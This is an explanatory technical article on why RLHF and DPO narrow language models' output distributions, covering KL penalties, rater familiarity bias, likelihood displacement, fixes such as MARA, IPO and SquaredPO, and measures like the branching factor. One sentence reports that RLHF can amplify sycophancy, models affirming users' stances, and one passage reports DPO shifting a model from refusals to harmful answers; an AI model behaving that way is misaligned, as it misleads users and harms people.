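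GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing the direction of the KL penalty reduces collapse less than one might expect. The direction is a common explanation for collapse because KL(new model‖reference model) only weakly penalizes dropping an answer. With the reversed penalty, the optimum is β p_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Equally rewarded responses again keep their reference ratio. In the original example with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, at β = 0.05, the probabilities are 0.973, 0.023 and 0.004. The top response has less than the earlier 99.99%, but the model would still give it almost every time.

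GX-Chen and colleagues disagree with Korbak and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. Both papers use the same formula and treat RLHF as matching a target distribution. Korbak and colleagues are right that any positive β rules out total collapse, because the tilted distribution never gives zero probability to a response that the reference model could produce. But as the arithmetic shows, this gives little protection when β is small. Korbak and colleagues also distinguish choosing a target from approximating it. GX-Chen and colleagues criticize the choice of target, because even a perfect optimizer would produce a narrow model.

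### A reward that equalizes good responses

GX-Chen and colleagues therefore propose a different target. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), adjusts the rewards so that all good responses are equally probable at the optimum. In each batch of samples, the training program finds the responses whose reward passes a threshold. Among these, it takes the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z. Each good response y then gets the reward

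r(z) + β ln [p_ref(z) / p_ref(y)]

Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards. The added term exactly cancels the anchor's higher probability under the reference model. In the example with two right answers, the reference model makes the first answer e times as likely as the second, so at β = 0.5 the second answer's reward rises from 1 to 1.5. The optimal probabilities change from 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 to 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01.

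In the simplest test of MARA, a 3B Qwen model earned a reward of 1 for writing either "1" or "2" in the right format. With ordinary training, all but one run ended up producing only one of the two numbers. With MARA, many runs produced both about equally often and still learned the format.

They also trained a 1.7B Qwen model on real chat prompts with one reward model, then tested it on creative prompts and scored its responses with another. The table below includes GRPO and RLOO, two standard algorithms that compare several responses to the same prompt. "Distinct responses" counts responses that differ in substance, and "semantic diversity" measures how much responses differ in meaning.

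| Training | Test reward | Distinct responses | Semantic diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, reversed penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors for distinct responses are about 0.25, so only the gain in the last row stands out, and only slightly. Every method left semantic diversity below the untrained model's. In a third test, on designing drug molecules, MARA found 4% more unique high-scoring molecules at one threshold (6,834 versus 6,569), but they weren't more varied in structure.

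The method has two drawbacks. A response that barely passes the threshold gets as much probability as an excellent one. The method also cancels the reference model's relative probabilities among high-scoring responses, which removes some of the protection they provide against text that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

### When raters prefer familiar text

For equally rewarded responses, the tilted distribution keeps the reference ratios. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human feedback makes those ratios more extreme, because raters favor familiar text. They cite psychological research showing that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easily processed text to be more truthful. Using a base model's log probability as the measure of familiarity, they write the reward as

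r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln p_ref(y)

plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels. Here r_true is the real quality of the response and α is the strength of the bias. To find the optimum, one substitutes this into the tilted distribution. The new factor, exp(α ln p_ref(y) / β), equals p_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, so

p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among equally good responses, the last factor is constant, so each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. Lowering the temperature has the same effect, because temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T.

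The three-answer example was a case of this. Its rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 are half the logits of 2, 1 and 0, so raters with α = 0.5 and no other preferences would produce them. At β = 0.5 the exponent is 2, which is why the tilted distribution matched sampling at temperature 0.5. At β = 0.05 the exponent is 11.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate correctness and helpfulness ratings for each response. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. In these pairs, the response with the higher average log probability per token tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and at 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5. Raising the difference in log probability between two responses from one standard deviation below its average to one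 above increased the chance of a higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points. In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

These results are good evidence that raters prefer probable text, but weaker evidence that the preference is a bias. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and the more probable one may be better written. The other four datasets have no control for correctness, and GPT-4 provided the labels in one of them.

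The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the derivation uses the log probability of the whole response, while the estimate uses the average per token. If reward rises by 0.57 per nat of average log probability, then for responses of 100 tokens it rises by only 0.0057 per nat of the total. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then 1.06. Putting 0.57 directly into the formula would give 6.7, but 100-token responses reach that exponent only when β is as low as 0.001. The bias could therefore explain much of the collapse when the penalty is very weak, but little of it when the penalty is stronger.

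Other rater biases can enter the same way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if raters favor responses that affirm the user's stance, the learned reward also favors agreement, and training can then amplify that bias.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues instead want the model to match how people's preferences are split. If 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, the model should favor coffee by 70 to 30. This requires a target distribution proportional to exp(r), without the reference model. In one of their examples, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know how its customers divide. But someone asking for a bug fix would presumably rather have the best answer every time.

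The tilted distribution matches this target only when β is 1 and the reference model gives the responses equal probability. At β = 1, the odds between two responses are the reference model's odds times the raters' odds. Suppose the reference model gives coffee 80% and tea 20%, and the raters prefer coffee 70–30. The odds are then 4 × 2.33 = 9.3, so coffee gets 90%. If the reference model instead gives tea 99%, coffee gets only 2%, even though most raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this mismatch "preference collapse". Lowering β doesn't solve the problem. At β = 0.1, the raters' odds are raised to the tenth power, and coffee goes from 2% to 98%, well above the raters' 70%.

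To see whether this happens in practice, they sampled pairs of responses from two small models. The reference model's preference within a pair was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's was more even. They suspect this is partly due to length, since each additional token lowers a response's probability. This weakens the evidence for collapse, because a short response recommending coffee can be far more probable than a long one recommending tea, yet the model may still recommend tea half the time across all wordings.

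Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which makes the exact optimum proportional to exp(r). Used alone, the bonus failed with one of the models, OPT-1.3B, whose perplexity rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Almost all possible strings are meaningless, and without the reference model, only an unreliable reward kept the model from producing them. A second version applies the bonus only to responses whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. With Llama 2 7B, this reduced the divergence between the model's pairwise preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. But the output became less varied, with entropy falling from 1.05 to 0.79, and responses more than doubled in length.

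### Does training reach the tilted distribution?

Perfect training would produce the tilted distribution. Developers can't list every possible response, so they approximate this distribution with algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO). The program samples responses, scores each by its reward and the KL penalty, adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely, and repeats. The trained model can still differ from the tilted distribution.

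Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these updates themselves drive collapse. They analyze a softmax over a fixed set of outcomes, with one logit for each, that follows the gradient of average reward with no penalty. Each logit changes at the rate

probability of the outcome × (its reward − average reward)

The probability appears because training reinforces only what the model samples. An outcome that comes up more often gets more reinforcement, which makes it come up even more often.

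This can widen the probability gap between equally good answers. If the first two of the three earlier answers are right, the average reward is 0.91, so both right answers are 0.09 above average. The first logit rises at a rate of 0.67 × 0.09 = 0.060 and the second at 0.24 × 0.09 = 0.022. By the time the wrong answer has fallen from 9% to 0.3%, the right answers are at 91% and 9%. The tilted distribution would have kept them near 73% and 27%.

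When several answers are equally good, the average reward is the same however probability is divided among them, as *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. The paper's title is therefore not quite accurate in attributing the concentration to expected return. The concentration comes from the way the updates increase that reward, as *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) describes.

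The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty. Sinha and colleagues say that a penalty only opposes the pressure toward collapse. In their idealized setting, it would eventually overcome that pressure, because the penalized objective has only one optimum, the tilted distribution, and exact gradient ascent converges to it. This could take a very long time if β is small. GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with "1" and "2" suggests that real runs don't reach the optimum. The optimum would have preserved the original ratio between the two numbers, but nearly every run collapsed to one of them, and apparently not always the one that was more likely under the original model.

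Sinha and colleagues' remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by its probability, estimated from how often the outcome appears in a group of samples. Without a KL penalty, the model should then produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. They tested this with a 4B Gemma model on puzzles with a known, finite set of valid answers, but kept a KL penalty in every method. Switching from standard GRPO to their method raised the share of valid answers the model found from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% on logical expressions.

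Most RLHF prompts have no such list of answers. In a group of 16 open-ended responses, all 16 are likely to be worded differently, so each has a frequency of 1/16 and the division changes nothing. The method would need a way to group responses by meaning. Sinha and colleagues note that it also doesn't apply directly to PPO with a learned critic, a second network that estimates future reward.

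## What does direct preference optimization do, and why can preferred responses lose probability?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for the same tilted distribution as RLHF, but without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. Its loss measures how much the probability of the preferred response has increased relative to that of the rejected one. Training can therefore lower the loss while making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. This happens often in practice.

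### From the tilted distribution to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula for the tilted distribution, p*(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and solve it for the reward:

r(y) = β ln [p*(y) / p_ref(y)] + β ln Z

Nobody can compute Z, but it cancels, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Write y_w for the preferred response, y_l for the rejected one, and σ(t) for 1 / (1 + e^−t), which turns a reward gap into a probability. Replacing p* with the model in training, p, and applying log loss to the raters' choices gives the DPO loss:

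L = −ln σ( β ln [p(y_w) / p_ref(y_w)] − β ln [p(y_l) / p_ref(y_l)] )

This is the usual loss for fitting a reward model, except that a response's reward is now β times the log of its probability relative to the reference model. Call this implicit reward r̂. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β × σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) × [gradient of ln p(y_w) − gradient of ln p(y_l)]

Each training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the preferred response's log probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor in the middle is the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that a rater would choose the rejected response. It starts at 0.5 because the model begins as a copy of the reference, and it shrinks as the preferred response's implicit reward rises above the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this factor can cause the model to degenerate.

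The weight shrinks slowly when β is small. At β = 0.1, it falls to 0.1 only after the ratio between the two responses' probabilities has grown by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. For responses of 100 tokens, this growth averages only 0.22 nats per token.

### How the loss can fall while both responses lose probability

Suppose the reference model gives both the preferred and the rejected response a probability of 0.10, and β is 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69. Training then lowers the preferred response to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.001. The two log ratios are −0.69 and −4.61, their difference is 3.91, and the loss is 0.52. If the preferred response had doubled to 0.20 and the rejected one had halved to 0.05, the loss would be 0.63. The DPO loss is therefore lower for the first outcome, in which the pair's total probability drops from 0.20 to 0.051 and the lost 0.149 goes to responses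 that no rater compared.

If raters had compared every possible response, the differences between log ratios would determine the whole distribution, because probabilities must sum to 1. A typical dataset has only one pair per prompt, which determines only the ratio between those two responses' probabilities. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu et al., 2024) shows that DPO corresponds to minimizing KL(tilted distribution‖model), which heavily penalizes giving good responses very low probability. With one pair per prompt, this penalty gives little protection because the loss has no term for any other response.

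*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the KL penalty behind DPO doesn't prevent preferred responses from losing probability. The DPO loss also follows from a version of the RLHF objective that applies the penalty only to responses in the dataset. If t is a response's probability divided by its reference probability, the response contributes to the penalty in proportion to t ln t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. At the optimum of this version, every response in the dataset, including the preferred one, keeps at most 37% of its reference probability. The proof assumes only that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward.

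Rafailov and colleagues later offered another explanation, which *MaPPO* (2025) summarizes. If the preferred responses are typical samples from the reference model, the average of ln [p / p_ref] over them is −KL(p_ref‖p), which can never be positive, so any change to the model lowers their average log probability. This assumption fits the common practice of first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses. It can't be the full explanation, because Razin, Malladi and colleagues found the same drop in base models without this fine-tuning in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024).

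Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for the drop in the preferred response's probability. They consider it benign if the probability moves to responses about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. They suggest that displacement is often benign, because DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models.

### Where the probability goes

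*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives a counterexample with three possible responses and one comparison, in which a rater prefers the first response to the second.

| | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One solution that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF with PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose raters preferred the first of three possible responses to the second, and nobody rated the third. The reference model gives the first two equal probability and the third zero. If the trained model gives the first two probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is ln(1 + (b/a)^β). This loss is lowest when b = 0, for any a above zero, so the trained model can minimize it while giving the preferred response 10% and the unrated response 90%. RLHF can't produce that result, because its tilted distribution multiplies each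 response's reference probability by a factor based on reward, which leaves the third response at zero.

The contrast depends on the third response having a reference probability of exactly zero, which a softmax never produces. If that probability were one in a million and the reward model scored the third response 1.5 higher than the first, RLHF at β = 0.1 would also favor the third, by more than 6 to 1. The single comparison doesn't rule out such a score. In practice, PPO differs from DPO because it samples the model's own responses during training and applies the KL penalty to them. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one uncompared response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses improbable even though its reward model also overrated some of them.

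In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe a "squeezing effect", in which the freed probability tends to go to whatever was already most likely. Pushing down a token's log probability reverses the SFT update. The token's logit falls, and the other logits rise in proportion to their tokens' probabilities. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one with a step size of 1. The logits change by +0.90, +0.05, +0.04 and −0.99, and the new probabilities are 0.958, 0.023, 0.018 and 0.002. Although the rejected token started at only 0.01, the two middle tokens each lost more than half their probability to the first. The effect is strongest when the distribution is already peaked and the rejected token is already unlikely.

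The upward push on the preferred response can cancel the downward push's effect on other tokens. If both responses were single tokens following the same prompt, and training could set each logit freely, the two pushes would cancel for every other token's logit and the preferred token would always gain probability. In real responses, the contexts differ once the wording diverges, so only the downward push applies directly to later tokens of the rejected response. That push can also affect other responses because the network uses the same weights in every context.

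To test this, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8B parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, the preferred responses, the rejected ones and paraphrases of both all became less likely. For each preferred response, they also summed the log probability of the model's most likely token at every position. This total rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, a larger gain than the preferred responses had made during SFT. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good response, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this shift of probability toward them helps explain why some trained models repeat phrases.

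A preferred response can gain probability early in training before losing it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that after one training step on a single pair, the preferred response and close paraphrases of it became more likely. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the preferred response's log probability rose slowly at first and then declined, while the rejected response's fell throughout.

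### When the probability goes to the opposite answer

Razin and colleagues show that the probability lost by preferred responses can shift to something worse than a bland or repetitive response. They used DPO on a single prompt to train models to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

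| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |

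A preferred response can lose probability because of how the network computes logits. The network condenses the context into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and multiplies it by each token's own list to get that token's logit. Suppose each list holds a single number, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state by the difference between their numbers, which is +1. The logits then change by −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both, so "No" can lose probability. Real models use thousands of numbers per list, and training also adjusts the tokens' lists, but Razin and colleagues prove that similarity between the two responses' representations lowers the preferred one's probability.

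They then used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model itself and marked a refusal as better than a compliant answer. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of cases both responses were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B, because it moved probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

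### Adding a likelihood term

The most direct remedy is to add an SFT term, −ln p(y_w), to the loss, so that training also pushes the preferred response up by itself. Pal and colleagues proposed a more selective version, DPO-Positive, in *Smaug* (2024). It subtracts a penalty from the difference between the log ratios, but only if the preferred response has fallen below its reference probability:

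λ × max(0, ln [p_ref(y_w) / p(y_w)])

In the earlier example, the preferred response's probability halved, so the penalty is 0.69λ. With λ = 10, the loss would rise from 0.69 to 0.86 instead of falling to 0.52. The penalty disappears once the probability returns to its reference level, whereas a plain SFT term keeps pushing it toward 1. Neither term directly controls the probability of responses outside the pair.

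The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the choice of DPO-Positive for a Polish language model and says the method helps most when the two responses differ by only a few edits. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data increased refusals more.

### Bounding the gap with IPO

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) addresses a related weakness. Even if 80% of people would prefer one response, a dataset with only a few ratings of the pair may show unanimous agreement. Fitting a 100% preference exactly requires an infinite gap between the two responses' rewards, which drives the rejected response's probability to zero, whatever the value of β. This is less of a problem for RLHF in practice because developers regularize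 the reward model, which keeps the gap finite.

Their method, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets a finite target for the gap:

L = ( ln [p(y_w) / p_ref(y_w)] − ln [p(y_l) / p_ref(y_l)] − 1/(2τ) )²

Here τ is the strength of the KL penalty. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, so the ratio between the two responses' probabilities should grow 148-fold and then stop. This removes DPO's incentive to keep widening the gap. But *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio, not each response's distance from the reference. In the example, a preferred response at 0.05 and a rejected one at 0.00034 would give a loss of almost zero. Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO too, so IPO limits how far the pair separates but does not control where the probability goes.

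### Removing similar pairs

Pal and colleagues linked displacement to pairs with a small edit distance. Razin and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback and found that edit distance did not identify the pairs that caused displacement. They proposed the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score instead. To calculate it, they sum the model's hidden states over each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. When they trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores.

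Filtering by a length-adjusted CHES score raised the refusal rate in the safety experiment, but it kept only 5% of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell when the filter kept more than that. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that pairs of similar responses can hold useful information even if they are unsuitable for DPO's loss.

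Xu and colleagues found a drawback to filtering when they trained Llama 2 7B to put safety ahead of helpfulness. Each "also" row in the table adds a change to the row above it, and higher helpfulness scores are better.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Also SFT on safe responses before DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
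| Also removing pairs with two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also removing pairs with two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on new samples | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Removing pairs in which both responses were safe made the model much safer but also discarded the examples that taught it which safe response was more helpful. These scores measure behavior, so they don't show how much of each change came from displacement.

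### Training on the model's own responses

For the last DPO row, Xu and colleagues sampled new responses from the current model in each round (on-policy data) and labeled them with a reward model. This should help, according to Ren and Sutherland's analysis, because a response the model has just produced is less likely to be in the low-probability region, where lowering a response's probability does the most damage to the probabilities of other responses.

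They tested the same idea without new samples by running SFT on both the preferred and rejected responses before DPO. This made the rejected responses more likely at the start of DPO, and other responses then lost probability more slowly. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with one that had ordinary SFT. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude.

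But on-policy data alone don't prevent displacement. The refusal experiment used on-policy pairs, and it failed because two samples from the same model were often too similar. Sampling new responses reduces squeezing but can worsen the problem that CHES measures, so the two responses in each pair still need to be distinct. On-policy data also left DPO far behind PPO on competition programming problems, where Xu and colleagues' 34B model scored 15.2% after SFT, 0% after DPO, 3.2% after repeated on-policy DPO and 22.4% after PPO.

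### Newer changes to the loss

Pipano and colleagues replace the KL penalty's t ln t with (ln t)²/2, where t is a response's probability divided by its reference probability. The new term is lowest when the response keeps its reference probability. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, divides β by each response's own t. If the preferred response stays at its reference probability and the rejected one falls to a tenth of its own, the loss at β = 0.1 is 0.10, compared with 0.58 for DPO, so pushing the two probabilities further apart can reduce the loss much less.

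In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs, using either DPO or SquaredPO. With DPO, 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in every later epoch, compared with 4.21% with SquaredPO. DPO's win rate against the original model fell from 51.8% after one epoch to 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's stayed near 51%. SquaredPO therefore avoided DPO's decline but hardly improved on the original model, and preferred responses still lost some probability.

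Two other methods target squeezing more directly. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the downward push on rejected responses that are already very unlikely. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) penalizes the response that the reference model produces by always choosing its most likely token, since squeezed probability could collect there. On Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B chat models, this penalty gave higher win rates than DPO after correcting for response length. That is evidence of better responses, but it doesn't establish that the penalty stopped preferred responses from losing probability.

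## How large is the change, and which tokens does it fall on?

Alignment training seldom changes which token a model ranks first, but it makes the alternatives much less likely. Researchers who compared only top-ranked tokens concluded that alignment barely alters a model, while others who measured how widely a model spreads its probability found that alignment reduced the spread several-fold.

### Ranking an aligned model's tokens under its base model

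In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined where an aligned model departs from its base. They had the aligned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the aligned model's next token. They called the position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

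Over 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the tokens generated by the chat version of Llama 2 7B ranked first under the base model, and 92.2% ranked in the top three. The remaining 7.8% count as shifted, slightly above the 5% to 7% that the paper gives for its three pairs of 7B models. Two of the three aligned models had only SFT, and the third also had RLHF.

The tokens that shifted most often were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or related to safety, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Tokens with factual content mostly did not shift. In one answer, the unshifted tokens included "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length. The shift also shrank as the response went on. The KL divergence between the two models fell, and the base model's probability for the aligned model's token rose to nearly 1 by the end.

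The method makes agreement more likely because the base model predicts each token from the aligned model's preceding text. Once a response has begun "Thank you for asking! The", the base model only has to continue a polite answer, which it might never have begun on its own. The 77.7% therefore measures how well a base model can continue an aligned response, and is weak evidence of how often it would write one. In a 200-token response, the 7.8% of tokens that are shifted amount to about 16 tokens that the base model would have been unlikely to choose.

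These were 7B models from 2023, but the same ranking pattern appears in newer work on training with checkable answers. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) looks only at positions where the trained model's distribution differs strongly from the base model's. Even at these positions, about 30% of the trained model's top tokens already ranked first in the base model. Over 80% ranked in the base model's top three with one training recipe, and over 90% with another. Comparing only the top tokens would miss the large probability changes at the 30% of positions where the top token stayed the same.

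### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the spread directly. Their branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token:

BF = exp(H / N)

Here H is the entropy of the whole response and N is its length in tokens. A branching factor of 3 means that each token is, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among three options.

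Base Llama 2 and Llama 3 models typically had a branching factor two to five times that of their aligned versions. At the start of a response, the ratio could reach ten, for instance 12 against 1.2. These estimates came from 50 responses per prompt, sampled at temperature 1 from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. The tasks included exam questions, news, stories and strings of random characters.

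Differences of this size compound quickly. Over 20 tokens, a branching factor of 3 gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, equally likely paths, while a branching factor of 1.2 gives about 38.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, alignment accounted for close to 80% or more of the measured differences in branching factor on every task. Model size, model generation and the amount of detail in the prompt accounted for the rest.

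The branching factor usually falls as a response gets longer, in both base and aligned models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens and let it continue, the branching factor jumped and then fell again in both kinds of model. Next-token predictions therefore become more concentrated as a model conditions on its own text, and alignment makes the branching factor start lower and fall faster early on. This probably explains part of the fading that Lin and colleagues saw, since two models' predictions have less room to differ when each puts nearly all its probability on one token.

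A branching factor averaged over a whole output does not show at which steps the model has a choice. Suppose one model chooses evenly between two tokens at each of two steps, while another chooses evenly among four tokens at the first step and has no choice at the second. Both have a branching factor of 2, but in the second model the first token determines the rest of the output.

The gap also depends heavily on the task and the sampling settings. On science exam questions at temperature 0.6, Llama 3 70B had a branching factor of 1.31 and its Instruct version 1.28. This difference is much smaller than the gap at the start of a story, but over 200 tokens it would still give the base model about a hundred times as many paths.

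### How the top token can stay while its probability changes

Suppose five tokens could come next, with these probabilities:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Branching factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.8 |
| Aligned model | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1.3 |

Both models rank the tokens in the same order, so Lin and colleagues' method would count the position as unshifted. A program that always takes the top token would write the same text with either model. But a program that samples would choose the top token ten times in a row at such positions in only 0.1% of samples with the base model, compared with 60% with the aligned model.

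Changing a few tokens can also narrow the range of likely text after them. Yang and colleagues suggest that alignment training works mostly this way. In their view, the base model already has a narrow range of likely continuations for text that opens like an assistant's answer, and alignment training makes such openings likely.

In a test of this idea, the base version of Llama 3 70B wrote responses, and the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied one word wherever the base model's top token had a low probability. Most of these substitutions came early in the response, and the base model's branching factor dropped. So a base model can behave much more like an aligned one without any change to its weights.

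The test doesn't show that style is responsible. The smaller model supplied words exactly where the base model was least certain, and fixing an uncertain word would often narrow the range of likely continuations, whatever the word's style. The supplied words could also carry content. A comparison with equally definite words in no particular style would separate these possibilities.

### Why temperature and other sampling settings matter less

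Sampling settings change the balance between the most probable token and the other tokens, so they have little effect when the others have almost no probability. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy on science exam questions under several settings. The table compares the most restrictive (temperature 0.6, with the least probable tokens removed) with the least restrictive (temperature 1, with every token allowed).

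| Model | Cautious | Loose | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10.0% |

Each aligned model lost less than its own base model did. Yang and colleagues describe the drop for aligned models as typically under 10%, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost almost 20%, slightly more than the 70B base model. The last model in the table, which writes long reasoning before it answers, was the least sensitive of the 8B models.

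For the same reason, raising the temperature restores little variety. In the five-token example, the aligned model's top token still has a probability of 0.82 at temperature 1.5.

### Is alignment "superficial"?

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023, after turning a base model into a capable assistant with 1,000 well-chosen examples. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which format to use with people. Lin and colleagues took their own token counts as direct support for the hypothesis. They also showed that a base model given a fixed prompt with three example answers could match or beat Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat in their own test of 1,000 instructions.

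In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They retrained only the base model's output layer, the matrix that turns the hidden state into logits, to imitate the aligned model's probabilities. Retraining this layer can shift probability from some words to others, but it can't change how the rest of the network processes the context.

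For Llama 2 7B and 13B, the new output layer reproduced all of the chat models' gains in avoiding unsafe and toxic responses, and an average of 58% of the gain on grade-school mathematics and 78% of the gain on truthfulness. It removed almost all of the KL divergence from the aligned model in roughly the first ten tokens, where the divergence had been largest, but some remained later in the response. Lin and colleagues' prompt did much worse on mathematics, raising the 7B model's accuracy from 3.7% to 4.9%, compared with 14.0% for the new output layer and 23.0% for the chat model.

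A count of shifted tokens can miss how much a single token matters, as one of their examples shows. Asked for the total cost of some pastries, the aligned model correctly added $204, $160 and $330 to get $694. The base model with the new output layer set out the same sum just as neatly but got $894. The answer depended on one shifted token in a long response, the first digit of the total, where the base model's top token was "8" and the aligned model's was "6".

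Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) object in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that style and ability improve at different rates. When they fine-tuned base models on increasing numbers of examples, formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept declining up to the largest training set, which had 7,500 examples for mathematics.

Raghavendra and colleagues also show that a judge's preferences can hide a difference in accuracy. Llama 3 8B answered 14.7% of mathematics problems correctly after training on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 general examples, and 46.5% after training on 1,000 mathematics examples. GPT-4o nevertheless preferred the responses of the model trained on general examples in 84.4% of comparisons, and those of the model trained on mathematics in 0.24%. They call the superficial alignment hypothesis an oversimplification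 at best.

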